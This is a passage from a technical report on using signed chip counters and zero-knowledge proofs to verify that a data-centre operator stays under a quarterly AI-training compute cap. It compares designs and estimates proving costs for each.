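The register, the quarter and the cap are public, while the counts and signatures stay with the operator. If a chip has no closing count, the program can add the total for running at full speed over the missing days, and the verifier won't learn that this happened.

The loop has to go through every chip in the register, because proving only that each reading came from some registered chip would let B count an idle chip twice. A membership proof is enough when the claim concerns a single machine. For example, *Proof of Cloud* (2025) outlines a proof that a rented machine's certificate belongs to an approved provider. The proof keeps the certificate private because it can reveal the machine's region.

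To prove that it ran the check, the operator first rewrites the check as a very long list of equations, such as "new total = old total + closing count − opening count". Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the general method: the prover commits to every intermediate value in the computation, then convinces the verifier, without revealing the values, that they satisfy all the equations. In many systems the prover encodes its whole record of the computation as polynomials, and the verifier tests them at a few random points instead of checking the equations one at a time. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the test points are drawn from a set with far more than d elements, the test will almost certainly catch even a single wrong step.

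Proving the additions takes little compute, but proving the signature checks takes much more. Chips usually hash a message before signing it, and ordinary hash functions mix bits in ways that take many equations to express. In Bünz and colleagues' tests, proving one run of SHA-256, a standard hash function, took 25,400 multiplications, against 64 for a 64-bit range proof. Each signature check needs a hash and then further arithmetic on very large numbers. Some systems therefore use hash functions designed for proofs. *VeriSBOM* (2026), which proves facts about lists of software components without publishing them, uses one called Poseidon. Metering would benefit only if chips signed Poseidon hashes, which is the manufacturer's decision.

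Operators can use a zkVM instead of writing the equations by hand. A zkVM proves that an ordinary program, written in a language such as Rust, ran correctly. *zk-X509* (2026) uses a zkVM called SP1 to let people prove an identity from digital certificates they already hold. SP1 has built-in shortcuts for SHA-256 and for RSA, a common signature method, so it could plausibly check signatures from hardware that was not designed for zero-knowledge proofs.

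Proofs about signed logs have an older precedent in Certificate Transparency, a system of public, append-only logs of the certificates that websites use to prove who they are. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) shows how someone can prove that a log left out an entry without revealing which one. The prover commits to the index numbers and timestamps of two other entries, then proves in zero knowledge that the log signed them, that the index numbers are adjacent, and that the missing entry's timestamp falls between theirs. This shows that the log skipped an entry that belonged between the two. The method combines the two designs here, since it starts from ordinary signatures on plain values and the prover adds the commitments afterwards.

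An operator choosing a proof system should check that it hides the readings. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems sold as "ZK" only make proofs short. Such a proof could leak part of the readings.

Here, unlike with signed commitments, the verifier can't tell whether the chips signed the counts by the deadline, because it never sees the individual counts arrive. The operator should therefore publish a Merkle root of all its signed counts by the deadline, and the program should check that every count it uses is under that root.

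### Proofs that check other proofs

B could prove everything at the end of the quarter or, if it has daily readings, spread the work out using a method called recursion. On day 1 it proves that the day's 20,000 readings are valid and add up to some hidden total. On day 2 it proves the same for the new readings, and the program also checks day 1's proof and adds the new usage to the old total. This continues until day 90, when the program compares the total with the cap. The verifier checks only the last proof, because that proof can't be valid unless the one before it was, and so on back to the start.

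The running total has to stay sealed as it passes from one proof to the next. If B published it every day, the verifier could subtract each day's total from the next to get B's daily usage. The first proof also has to start from a known state, with a total of zero and the previous quarter's closing counts. Otherwise, B could start the chain from any values it chose.

Besides avoiding a rush at the end of the quarter, recursion lets B prove its sites in parallel and combine the results. B can also delete old readings once it has folded them into the chain, though it may want to keep them in case of a dispute. The final proof needn't grow with the log, either. *VeriSBOM* processes its lists of components with a folding method called Nova, which keeps the accumulated proof the same size however long the list is. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) folds a proof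 for every step of a model's fine-tuning into one certificate of about 4 to 6 MB, which takes less than 200 milliseconds to check.

### What the verifier learns and what the chip must do

| | Signed commitments | Signed plain readings |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier sees | Every chip's identity, when it reported, any missing reports, and whether the total is under the cap | The register or its Merkle root, the root of the signed counts, and whether the total is under the cap |
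| The chip must | Keep a running count, pick good random numbers, compute commitments and sign them | Keep a running count and sign it |
| The operator must | Add up the random numbers and make one short range proof | Prove every signature check |
| The rule can be | A limit on a sum | Anything a program can check |

With signed commitments, the verifier learns how many chips the operator runs. That matters only if the verifier doesn't hold the register, for example because a neutral body keeps it and the verifiers are rival states. With signed plain readings instead, such a verifier would need only the register's Merkle root, which doesn't reveal how many chips are on the list.

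If chips reported whenever a job finished, the reporting times would give the verifier a schedule of B's jobs, even if it opened no commitments. Reporting at fixed times prevents this, but missing reports would still show which chips had failed and for how long. In the second design, the operator reveals none of this to the verifier.

Sealed readings also let the verifier request proofs about parts of the total. It can multiply together any subset of the commitments it holds, such as those from one site, and ask for a range proof on that subset. If the chips report daily, it can do the same for a single week. The mathematics doesn't prevent these requests, so the agreement has to prohibit them. The second design doesn't give the verifier separate commitments that it could regroup.

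Commitments let the verifier do the addition itself, with arithmetic that a competent programmer could reimplement in an afternoon, and the only proof it has to check is a short range proof. The verifier can also give some chips more weight by raising their commitments to a fixed power, such as squaring them if the rule counts those chips' operations double. A rule that isn't a sum, such as "no more than 1,000 chips may exceed half of peak speed on the same day", would need further proofs.

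Neither design requires much computation from the chip, since a commitment takes much the same arithmetic as many common signatures. But a manufacturer would have to build commitments in, and the other parties would have to trust the chip's random number generator. Signing a plain count is closer to what chips with signing keys already do. Both designs need a count that the operator can't tamper with, and neither can supply one. The same is true of any signed log. According to a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, IETF (2026), its ledger for device data provides evidence of tampering only after a gateway has committed the data, and doesn't prove that the measurements were true or that a compromised gateway passed all of them on.

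### Has anyone built this for AI chips?

Nobody appears to have built either design for AI accelerators. A November 2026 review by Xia and colleagues sorts existing zero-knowledge systems for AI into proofs about running models, proofs about training them, and audits of particular training properties. None of the systems it lists proves anything about a chip's usage counter.

The closest working system comes from computer networking. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for internet providers to prove claims such as a low rate of lost packets without handing over their traffic logs. Each router regularly publishes a hash of its log. The provider then runs a program inside RISC Zero, a zkVM, which checks the logs against the published hashes, verifies the proof from the previous round and updates the combined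 record. Clients can query that record and get a proof with each answer. Most of the second design is the same, with chips in place of routers and FLOP in place of lost packets. An and colleagues call their prototype preliminary and not ready for large-scale use. They also assume that routers record traffic honestly and that the provider cheats only afterwards. Chip metering can't rely on that assumption, because the operator has the chip in its own building.

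*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes a similar proof for water treatment. A plant commits to 1,024 rows of private sensor data and proves that 32 sampled rows obey the physical rules of the process. The proof is 806 bytes and took 12 seconds to make on a desktop-class Apple processor. Sampling works well when violations affect many rows, but it can't support a cap on a sum, because one reading large enough to break the cap would escape a sample of 32 about 97% of the time.

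The nearest thing to this on actual GPUs is Penrose, which McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) designed to let chip makers learn how customers use their products. Each GPU encrypts its performance counters, a server adds up the encrypted values without being able to read them, and the chip maker decrypts only the combined result. McDougall and colleagues tested it on 32 GPUs for 400 hours and simulated 100,000. The average slowdown was 0.045%, which suggests that counters can be collected privately without slowing the chips much. But Penrose has no cap, assumes that the servers follow the protocol, and doesn't require GPU owners to prove that their figures are true.

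Work aimed at AI rules is still at the proposal stage. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang include a running FLOP total in their plan for proving training runs. The developer commits to a maximum before training starts, and each proof adds its step's FLOP to the total and checks that it is still under the maximum. The running total is public in this design, so the operators here would want to seal it. The total is also calculated from the declared training procedure rather than read from a counter on the chip. The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Cankaya lists zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative fallback to replay, if and when they mature.

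## What does it cost to prove claims about usage logs?

Neither design has a working version to time, so estimates of computing time for operator B have to be scaled up from measurements of the parts to its 20,000 chips and 1.8 million daily readings. With signed commitments, B's work takes milliseconds and the verifier's takes a few minutes. With signed plain readings, B needs between ten seconds and about two and a half months on a handful of machines, depending mostly on which signature scheme the chips use and how many signatures B has to check.

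### The price of signed commitments

B's only significant computation is the range proof, which took 29 milliseconds in the Bulletproofs tests. The verifier does the rest, including checking the signatures. An ordinary processor core checks a signature of a common type in very roughly a tenth of a millisecond, so 1.8 million take about three minutes. If B submits only an opening and a closing count for each chip, there are 40,000 signatures, and checking them takes about four seconds. With Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, the verifier can also check many signatures with one combined equation, which roughly halves the time.

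The verifier then multiplies the commitments together. In real systems, the commitments are mostly points on an elliptic curve, and combining two points takes 16 or more multiplications of large numbers, according to Computer Architecture Today, a blog about chip design. This takes about a microsecond, or two seconds for the whole quarter. At 32 bytes for a commitment and 64 for a signature, B has to send about 170 MB for the daily readings, or 4 MB for the 40,000 counts.

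All of these figures except the one for the range proof are estimates. The design would still be practical if the estimates were off by a factor of a hundred.

### Hashes have become cheap to prove

With signed plain readings, B has to prove that it hashed every reading and checked every signature. SHA-256 processes its input in 64-byte blocks, and processing one block is called a compression. A reading is a chip number, a date and a count, so it fits in one block.

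*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) reports the best figure for SHA-256, 42,000 compressions proved per second on one core of an Apple M4 Max, a laptop processor. At that rate, B's daily readings take about 43 seconds and hourly readings about 17 minutes. B also has to prove the Merkle tree over the readings, which has about as many internal hashes as there are readings. Each internal hash takes two compressions, because two 32-byte fingerprints fill one block and the padding that SHA-256 always appends needs another. That triples the totals, to about 2 minutes for daily readings and 51 minutes for hourly ones.

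Proving speed varies widely with hardware. With BLAKE3, a newer hash function, Flock proves 82,000 compressions per second on one M4 Max core and 660,000 on ten. Fractalyze's *flock-zorch*, an independent version for graphics cards, proved 131,072 in 0.62 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 5090, or about 210,000 per second. The original code took 10.7 seconds for the same job on a Ryzen 9 desktop processor, because its fastest routines run only on ARM processors such as Apple's. B's servers might therefore be several times slower than the laptop. *Sable* (2026), a proof system for running language models, is slightly faster than Flock on ten cores, proving 262,144 BLAKE3 compressions in 0.33 seconds.

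Proving the sum of the readings takes very little time by comparison. Oshitani found in *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* that the zkVM SP1 took about 63 nanoseconds to prove each step of a simple operation on four RTX 4090 graphics cards. If the program needs 50 such steps per reading, which is a guess, proving the sum of all 1.8 million readings would take about six seconds.

B can't assume that Flock hides the readings, which is a serious drawback here. In announcing the system, Rothblum describes a short receipt showing that a computation was correct, but doesn't claim that the receipt keeps the inputs secret. *VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add hiding to proof systems built on hashes. In their test, this made proving about 3% slower, checking 22% slower and the proof 12% larger. The test used a system that does arithmetic modulo a 31-bit prime, whereas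 Flock works directly on bits, so its overhead could differ. Even if the overhead were ten times higher, the hashing would still take minutes.

### Why signatures cost so much more

P-256 is a common elliptic curve for ECDSA, the signature method that many chips and websites use. Checking one signature requires multiplying two points on the curve by 256-bit numbers. According to Computer Architecture Today, multiplying one point takes up to 255 point doublings and 255 point additions. Each doubling or addition takes 16 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, so the whole check takes up to about 16,000. Many proof systems work with 31-bit numbers, so the prover has to split each 256-bit number into pieces and multiply the pieces with one another. If the pieces are single bytes, each 256-bit multiplication becomes 1,024 small ones. SHA-256, by contrast, needs about 25,000 multiplications, all on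 single bits.

In the earlier example of proving identity from existing certificates, each proof checks three signatures. *zk-X509* reports 11.8 million SP1 cycles (steps of the simulated processor) with P-256, 17.4 million with RSA-2048 and 47.8 million with P-384, a larger curve. The hashing is negligible by comparison.

Cycle counts are a poor predictor of proving time. Oshitani found that one cycle took from 63 to 930 nanoseconds, depending on the operation. At those rates, a P-256 check of 3.9 million cycles would take between 0.25 and 3.7 seconds on those four graphics cards.

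Direct timings vary just as much. Each row below is for a single ECDSA check. The Miden and Barretenberg figures come from the *Benchmarks Report* (2026), a neutral comparison of 15 systems. The others come from *PQ provers for P2PKH outputs*, which tested proofs of Bitcoin address ownership, so they also include one SHA-256 hash.

| System | Processor | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
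|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miden | Apple M1 | 0.35 s | 0.9 ms | 64 KB |
| Barretenberg | Apple M1 | 1.1 s | about 33 ms | 16 KB |
| Ligero | Apple M2 Max | 4 s | 2 s | 4.2 MB |
| STWO-Cairo | Apple M2 Max | 8 s | 50 ms | 5.6 MB |
| SP1 | Apple M2 Max | 1 min | 2 s | 10 MB |
| RISC Zero | Apple M2 Max | 2 min | 0.1 s | 2 MB |

The Bitcoin timings were about six months old when they were published, and such figures go out of date quickly. *PP-Mark* (2026), which proves that an AI-generated image carries a watermark, needed 48.6 seconds and a 40.7 MB proof with version 5 of SP1. With version 6.3.1, the proof was 2.8 MB and the projected time was 17 seconds, although the program had also changed. Hulek, Peresini and Homoliak (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Contract-Validated Benchmarking of Zero-Knowledge Proving Systems*, warn that published benchmarks often differ in workload, hardware and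 type of proof, which makes them hard to compare.

*Prezta* (2026), which proves that a system applied its access rules correctly, used the built-in routines for hashing and large-number arithmetic in RISC Zero, a zkVM. These routines made RSA checks 10 to 100 times faster to prove, but the checks were still the bottleneck. Specialised circuits could prove them in about 2 seconds, but the developers couldn't integrate those circuits with RISC Zero.

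### Estimates for operator B

Multiplying the SP1 figures by B's 40,000 opening and closing counts gives a proving time of 2.8 to 41 hours on four RTX 4090s. By the same calculation, all 1.8 million daily readings would take 5 to 76 days.

ProveKit provides a second estimate. It is one of only two systems in the *Benchmarks Report* that combine hidden inputs, resistance to quantum computers and the usual 128-bit security level. It proved an ECDSA check in 2.35 seconds on the M1, or 26 hours for 40,000 signatures and 49 days for 1.8 million. These figures are probably too high, because a proof of a single signature has fixed overhead that a large batch would share. For example, the same report found that another system, Binius, took 103 milliseconds to prove a 2 KB SHA-256 hash, or about 320 compressions per second. Rothblum's comparison with Flock implies about 5,000 per second for Binius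 in large batches, though on one core of a newer processor.

A third estimate comes from proving whole blocks of Ethereum transactions, which companies compete to do quickly. *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta* (Sun, 2026) reports an average of 4.4 seconds and about $0.01 per block on 16 RTX 5090s. If a block holds about 200 transactions, each with its own ECDSA signature, then 40,000 signatures are equivalent to 200 blocks, which would take 15 minutes and cost $2 to prove. All 1.8 million would take 11 hours and cost $90. Proving a block includes a lot of work besides checking signatures, so B's real cost could be lower, provided its chips used a curve that OpenVM handles as efficiently as Ethereum's.

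Even the worst of these figures is small for B. Four graphics cards running for 76 days use about 300 card-days, while B's own chips run for 1.8 million chip-days in the quarter. B can also split the work across more machines.

### Which signature should the chip use?

If the manufacturer can choose the signature scheme, one built only from hashes probably takes the least compute to prove. Rothblum cites a scheme proposed for Ethereum in which checking one signature takes about 160 hashes. With BLAKE3, Flock running on ten cores is fast enough to prove about 4,000 of these checks per second, counting only the hashing.

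| How B proves its signatures (all estimates) | 40,000 counts | 1.8 million readings |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 in SP1, four RTX 4090s | 2.8 to 41 hours | 5 to 76 days |
| ECDSA in ProveKit, one Apple M1 | 26 hours | 49 days |
| ECDSA in OpenVM 2.0, sixteen RTX 5090s | 15 minutes | 11 hours |
| 160-hash signatures in Flock, ten M4 Max cores | 10 seconds | 7 minutes |

Schemes that need this little computation require the chip to hold a long list of one-time keys and never sign two different messages with the same one, or someone could forge a signature. This is inconvenient for a general-purpose signing chip but works well for a meter that signs once per period, since the period number can determine which key to use. Ten years of daily readings need only about 3,650 keys. But the chip must refuse to sign a second count for the same day, which again requires memory that the operator can't roll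 back.

Some hash-based signatures take a long time to prove. SPHINCS+, a standardised scheme that doesn't require signers to track which one-time keys they have used, needs far more hashing than schemes that do. *PQ provers for P2PKH outputs* reports that proving a single check of one of its larger variants took 97 minutes in SP1 and 9 hours in RISC Zero. ML-DSA, the main US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, took 4.5 minutes in SP1 and 21 minutes in RISC Zero at its highest security level. A manufacturer could have good reasons to adopt either scheme, but doing so could make B's proof take many times longer.

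Among today's ordinary signatures, P-256 is a sensible choice, but P-384 is a poor one because it takes four times as much work to prove. This is inconvenient because the identity key built into Nvidia's H100 is a P-384 key. Ed25519 may take slightly less work than ECDSA, since a commenter on the Bitcoin post noted that signatures of its general type need less arithmetic to check.

Each chip could also sign less often by hashing its daily readings into a chain and signing only the last link. B would then prove 20,000 signature checks and 1.8 million hashes, which take little compute to prove. B doesn't need to check the opening counts again if its proof builds on the previous quarter's.

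### What changes when the log never stops

B could do all the proving at the end of the quarter or fold each day's readings into a running proof. With P-256 signatures, proving a day's 20,000 readings would take four RTX 4090s between 1.4 and 20 hours, so they could just about keep up. If the readings were hourly instead of daily, B would need between 6 and 81 cards.

Chaining proofs adds work. *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) compares two ways of proving a sequence of logged steps in RISC Zero. Chaining the proofs took more work per step, while combining separate proofs at the end produced a larger result. Checking took between 0.04 seconds for one step and 0.73 seconds for a combined proof of 30. Either method is fine for a verifier who checks once a quarter, so B can pick whichever is easier to run.

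If the chips sign running totals, B doesn't have to redo anything when readings arrive late. The daily proof carries forward a Merkle root over every chip's last accepted count. When a new count arrives, the program adds the difference between it and the last accepted count to the sealed total, then updates that chip's entry. Until then, the entry stays the same. On the last day, the program applies the full-speed rule to any chip whose entry is out of date. Recomputing the old and new trees takes about 120,000 compressions a day, or three seconds at Flock's single-core speed.

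Suppose 200 of B's chips die halfway through the quarter. Counting them at full speed for the remaining 45 days adds 7.8×10^23 FLOP to B's total, less than 1% of the cap. Hourly readings would remove at most one day of this count per dead chip, or about 0.02% of the cap, but would require 24 times as many readings. There is therefore little reason to log more often than daily when the cap applies to a quarterly total. The proof can also arrive a week late without much harm to the verifier, because the published Merkle root already fixes B's counts.

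### How ready are the parts?

The design with signed commitments needs new chips but no new cryptography. Ordinary signatures are widely used, and Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides payment amounts, has relied on Bulletproofs or a close successor since 2018.

SP1 and RISC Zero are also in production, mostly for blockchains. Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) chose them for *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* as the most mature and widely used zkVMs. They found that ordinary compiler settings cut proving time by about half on average, so an early version of B's program could easily take twice as long to prove as it would with those settings. An outside audit of Succinct, the company behind SP1, describes a flaw that could break soundness (Code4rena, 2025).

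The methods for keeping the readings hidden are less mature than those for proving the arithmetic. According to Dalal and Hemo, in *VEIL*, SP1 hides private data only through a final step that wraps the finished proof in another one, using an older system called Groth16. B would run this step once a quarter and end up with a proof of a few hundred bytes. But Groth16 relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer could be used to forge its proofs. Succinct plans to replace the wrapper with VEIL. VEIL is still a prototype, but Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, describes using Claude to formalise its main theorems for a computer proof checker.

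OpenVM 2.0 was a pre-production release in April 2026, and its developers have since moved it to production, according to a release post listed in *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026). Sun puts its security at 100 bits, below the usual 128, and its proofs at under 300 KB. Flock is the least ready. Rothblum calls it a research prototype and advises against production use. He and his colleagues are looking at how to build its methods into SP1, which would reduce the computation needed for hashing in a system that can also check signatures and add up readings.

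## Can a proof cover the training computation itself?

Adding up signed readings works only if the verifier trusts the counter inside each chip. An operator could avoid relying on counters by proving the training computation itself, since the computation determines the number of operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter (a number that training adjusts) for every token, or word fragment, of training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, would therefore have taken about 3.8×10^25 FLOP.

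Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues published a plan for such a proof in June 2026. They have measured a few of its parts, but nobody has built the whole system.

### Why nobody proves every operation

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. When the entries are whole numbers, Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut for checking whether A × B = C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and r is (2, 1). The correct C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and both results are (60, 136). If the operator had put 23 in place of 22, C × r would be (61, 136), which doesn't match. For matrices thousands of entries wide, this check takes thousands of times less work than redoing the multiplication.

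AI chips work with rounded fractions, though, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. If every result keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The two sides of Freivalds' check add in different orders, so the check can reject a correct product. Most systems for proving things about AI models avoid this by converting the model to integers first, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU did.

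Proving the rounded arithmetic one step at a time is exact but extremely slow. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 90 equations for each multiplication and addition, and they assume that a GPU can prove a million equations per second. One typical matrix product in Llama 3.1 405B would need 5×10^13 equations, or about 19 months of proving on one GPU. The same GPU computes the product itself in roughly a millisecond.

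The integer route takes less compute but is still impractical for a whole run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the compute needed for training by about 5×10^5. At that rate, if B's chips spent a quarter on a run, they would need more than 120,000 years to prove it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that figure for existing methods, which prove a computation from start to finish.

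### Commit to everything, prove a sample

Their plan is for the operator to commit to the whole computation and then prove only the pieces that the verifier picks at random.

Before training, the operator publishes a hash that covers the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists the model's dimensions, every operation in a training step, the number formats and the order in which chips add numbers. The operator keeps the specification private but publishes a maximum FLOP total. The verifier then picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the operator trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification. This links the committed specification to a computation the operator actually ran.

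During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate values in every layer of the model, at every step. The operator publishes the roots in a chain, so changing an entry would change every later one. Verifier-owned taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic. Without the taps, an operator could invent a consistent set of roots for a computation that never happened. A cheaper version replaces the taps with network cards that sign their own reports, but a capable adversary might tamper with the cards' software.

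The verifier has to keep its random choice of what to check secret until the operator can no longer change anything, because an operator that knew it earlier could cheat on the parts that won't be checked. The verifier commits to a random seed before training. When the run ends, it signs the last link of the operator's chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and entries to check.

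To answer a challenge, the operator loads the weights it saved for that step, reruns the step and gives the intermediate values to a zkVM. The zkVM checks that the values match the published roots and recomputes only the selected entries, using the GPU's exact rounding. The operator must therefore be able to reproduce any step to the last bit. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up about 810 GB, so saving them for the last 100 steps takes about 81 TB. For older steps, the operator would have to replay the training from a saved checkpoint.

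Each proof also checks the running FLOP total against the committed maximum.

### How few samples are enough

A verifier that checks k random entries in a table misses all the wrong ones with probability (1 − f)^k, where f is the fraction of entries that are wrong. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend k = 4,605. With 1% of entries wrong, the chance of a miss is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20.

Sampling saves so much because the required number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the table. The matrix product that would take 19 months to prove has about 33.5 million entries, and the verifier checks one in 7,300 of them. Over a whole training step, sampling makes the proof roughly 100,000 times smaller.

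Small deviations are harder to catch. The verifier needs 46,052 samples to get the same confidence when only 0.1% of entries are wrong. With 4,605 samples, it would almost certainly miss a single wrong entry among 33.5 million.

The figure of 10^-20 also applies only to a table that the verifier checks. To detect fraud in a whole run, the verifier must also sample at least one falsified step. If the operator falsified 1% of the steps and the verifier samples 1,000, the chance that it misses them all is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3×10^-5. If the operator falsified one step in 100,000, the chance of sampling that step is 1%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this "detection-grade" verification, as opposed to cryptographic certainty.

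This weakness matters less for a FLOP cap here than in a sampled usage log, because the specification fixes how many FLOP each step takes. An operator therefore has to falsify many steps to hide much computation.

Some ways of under-declaring compute are especially easy to catch. If the real model is wider than the declared one, the Merkle tree of its weights has the wrong shape, which a single opening reveals. If the operator runs extra steps, the taps count more rounds of traffic than the published chain has entries. If it trains on α times as much data as it declared, each random check lands on declared data with probability 1/α, so Q checks all miss the undeclared data with probability α^−Q. For a 99% chance of detection, two checks are enough to catch a tenfold excess, seven to catch a doubling and 49 to catch a 10% excess. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of a set of such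 checks at $15,000 to $25,000.

Verifying that the operator followed the whole procedure costs more. These are their estimates for Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the verifier challenges | Proving time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, in one direction | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

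One suggested mix of proofs would cover 10,000 single operations, 500 layers, 100 six-layer runs and 10 full steps. It would cost $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Proving 1,000 full steps would cost $14 million.

### How solid are the estimates?

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect their plan to add 2% to 10% overhead to training, mostly from making the GPUs reproduce every step exactly. In their test of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, exact reproduction slowed training by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. Hashing the intermediate values, the other main source of overhead, would add 0.5% to 1.5%, assuming better code than they have now.

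Large runs also split each matrix among the GPUs in a server, which then add up their partial results. Nvidia's fast software doesn't add large tables in a fixed order, and the settings that fix the order lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a custom routine could avoid the loss.

The proving costs assume a speed of a million equations per second per GPU, which the paper calls approximate and possibly optimistic, and a batch of 2,048 tokens. If Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B in 100,000 steps, the run length used in the paper's costing, each step would have processed about 156 million tokens. The verifier would therefore also have to sample batches within each step, or pay far more than $14,000 to prove a full step.

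Their 36-month forecast is shorter than the six to ten years forecast for custom verification chips, but it depends on progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has done this in the GPU's own arithmetic for a language model of even a million parameters, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that failing to solve this problem would mean redesigning the protocol.

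The plan also leaves out much of what frontier developers do. It covers only the first stage of training, and only for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use a small part of their weights for each token, and which part depends on the data, so the operator would have to commit to those choices as well. The plan also omits reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored outputs. That is a problem for a legal threshold, since California's law counts the compute used for reinforcement learning. The taps also can't capture traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

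Honest operators may have trouble too, because GPUs occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 such errors in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. In a run of 100,000 steps, they could affect up to 1% of the steps, and a single error looks the same as a deliberate change.

### What people have measured

Proofs of inference are much further along than proofs of training. According to the workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups have been closing the cost gap over the past two years.

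Anthropic released one of the fastest systems, FlashProve, in November 2026. It proves that a model with committed weights produced a particular reply, without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development as a possible use. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, one H100 proved about 110 tokens per second. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times at the heaviest load, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check.

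These ratios are thousands of times lower than 5×10^5, but they are for a narrower task. FlashProve proves the computation of an integer version of the model, and *Sable* reports that this version's top-ranked next token differs from the original model's at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. By default, FlashProve also checks only one token per window of 1,024. Sable proves whole replies using 41 to 50 times the resources of inference, but its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the operator's weights. Whole-reply proofs that do hide the data are also feasible for small models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3.

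*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, describes an attempt to prove the arithmetic that GPUs actually do. The method samples pieces of the computation and checks that each result is within the rounding error expected for that operation. In calibration tests on five models, the check rejected none of 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU. With the default settings, the verifier accepts a reply as long as less than half of the computation is wrong. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving.

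Proofs of training are much slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network that is tiny by current standards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a proving time of 250 seconds for one step of light fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter language model.

Liang and colleagues therefore prove a finished model's test score instead of its training. The operator commits to the model, the auditor picks the test data, and the operator proves the model's score on it. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could support a rule about what a model can do, but not a FLOP cap, because a score doesn't show how much computation went into the model.

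### Can random challenges make a millionfold overhead affordable?

Suppose a proof takes a million times as much computing power as the computation it covers, and an operator sets aside 0.1% of its computing power for proofs. It can then prove a billionth of its work. That might be enough for inference. If the verifier challenges one token in a billion, an operator can expect to produce about a billion false tokens before a challenge hits one. If it used those tokens to send out hidden data, it could send a few gigabytes before then.

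A token depends on all the text before it, so proving one token from scratch could mean proving the model's work on 10,000 earlier tokens. Each proof would then take 10,000 times more computation. The operator can avoid this by committing to the model's working memory after every token and proving only the step from one state to the next. But a false step could then carry a whole memory update instead of one token. If an update is 30 KB, a billion false steps could carry 30 TB. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rule being enforced, and it would matter most for a training ban that relies on preventing data centres from exchanging large updates.

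For training, the difficulty is that the pieces must be very small. The operator in this example could prove only 10^17 FLOP out of a run of 10^26. To catch a cheat that affects 1% of the work with 99% probability, the verifier needs 459 samples, so each can cover at most 2.2×10^14 FLOP, or about half a second's work for one of B's chips. B would have to commit to the inputs and outputs of about 460 billion such pieces.

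Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already plan to commit to tables at about this level of detail, since a single large matrix product takes around 10^12 FLOP. If the overhead were a factor of 100 instead of a million, as the FlashProve measurements suggest it might become, each piece could cover an hour and a half of a chip's work.

A millionfold overhead probably doesn't rule out proofs of training. The harder part is keeping complete records and reproducing any piece of them on demand. Cankaya's proposed replay scheme would need the same kind of records.

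### Work the operator never declares

Even a perfect proof covers only the computation that the operator declared, so B could prove every step of one run and leave another undeclared. A trustworthy counter in the chip would also count the undeclared run. Without such a counter, the verifier would have to supplement the proofs with compute accounting against the chip register, or with sensors outside the chips.

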